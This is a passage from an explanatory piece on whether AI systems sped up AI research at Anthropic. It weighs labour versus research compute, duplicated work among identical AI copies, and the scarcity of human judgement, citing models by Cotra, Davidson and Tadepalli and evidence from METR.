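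In Cotra's account, the human workforce kept growing at about its old rate, so a forecaster who counted Anthropic's employees would have missed the tenfold increase. That increase is a rough estimate for one company, but it is larger than the gap between random entry and the square root, which is about sevenfold over thirteen years of growth in AI authors.

A tenfold increase of this kind also does more for research than a tenfold increase in the number of researchers. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so with λ = 0.5, it would take a hundred people to match one equally able person working ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

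Suppose AI systems made labour in the whole field ten times as productive for a year, after a long period of 11 percent growth. In Davidson's model, total effort to date would rise by about 110 percent that year, which is about 75 trials instead of 11. If talent had been growing at half the rate, there would be about 44 trials instead of 5.5. Slower growth in talent would still matter, but less than whether the forecaster had accounted for the AI systems.

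Hiring more people can dilute talent because later hires may be weaker than earlier ones. Copying an AI system avoids this because every copy is equally able. But identical copies might well have the same ideas, so duplicated work could become a bigger problem.

**Computing power.** Copies of an AI need chips to run on, and so do the experiments that test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

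Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used to run experiments, so it does not directly contradict METR, which was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration. It is hard to judge from outside how scarce compute for experiments is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

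Good judgement may be scarce too. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is less certain how much AI helps people decide which problems are worth an expensive experiment. If people still make most of those decisions, a laboratory's progress could depend heavily on a few of its researchers even when AI does most of the work.
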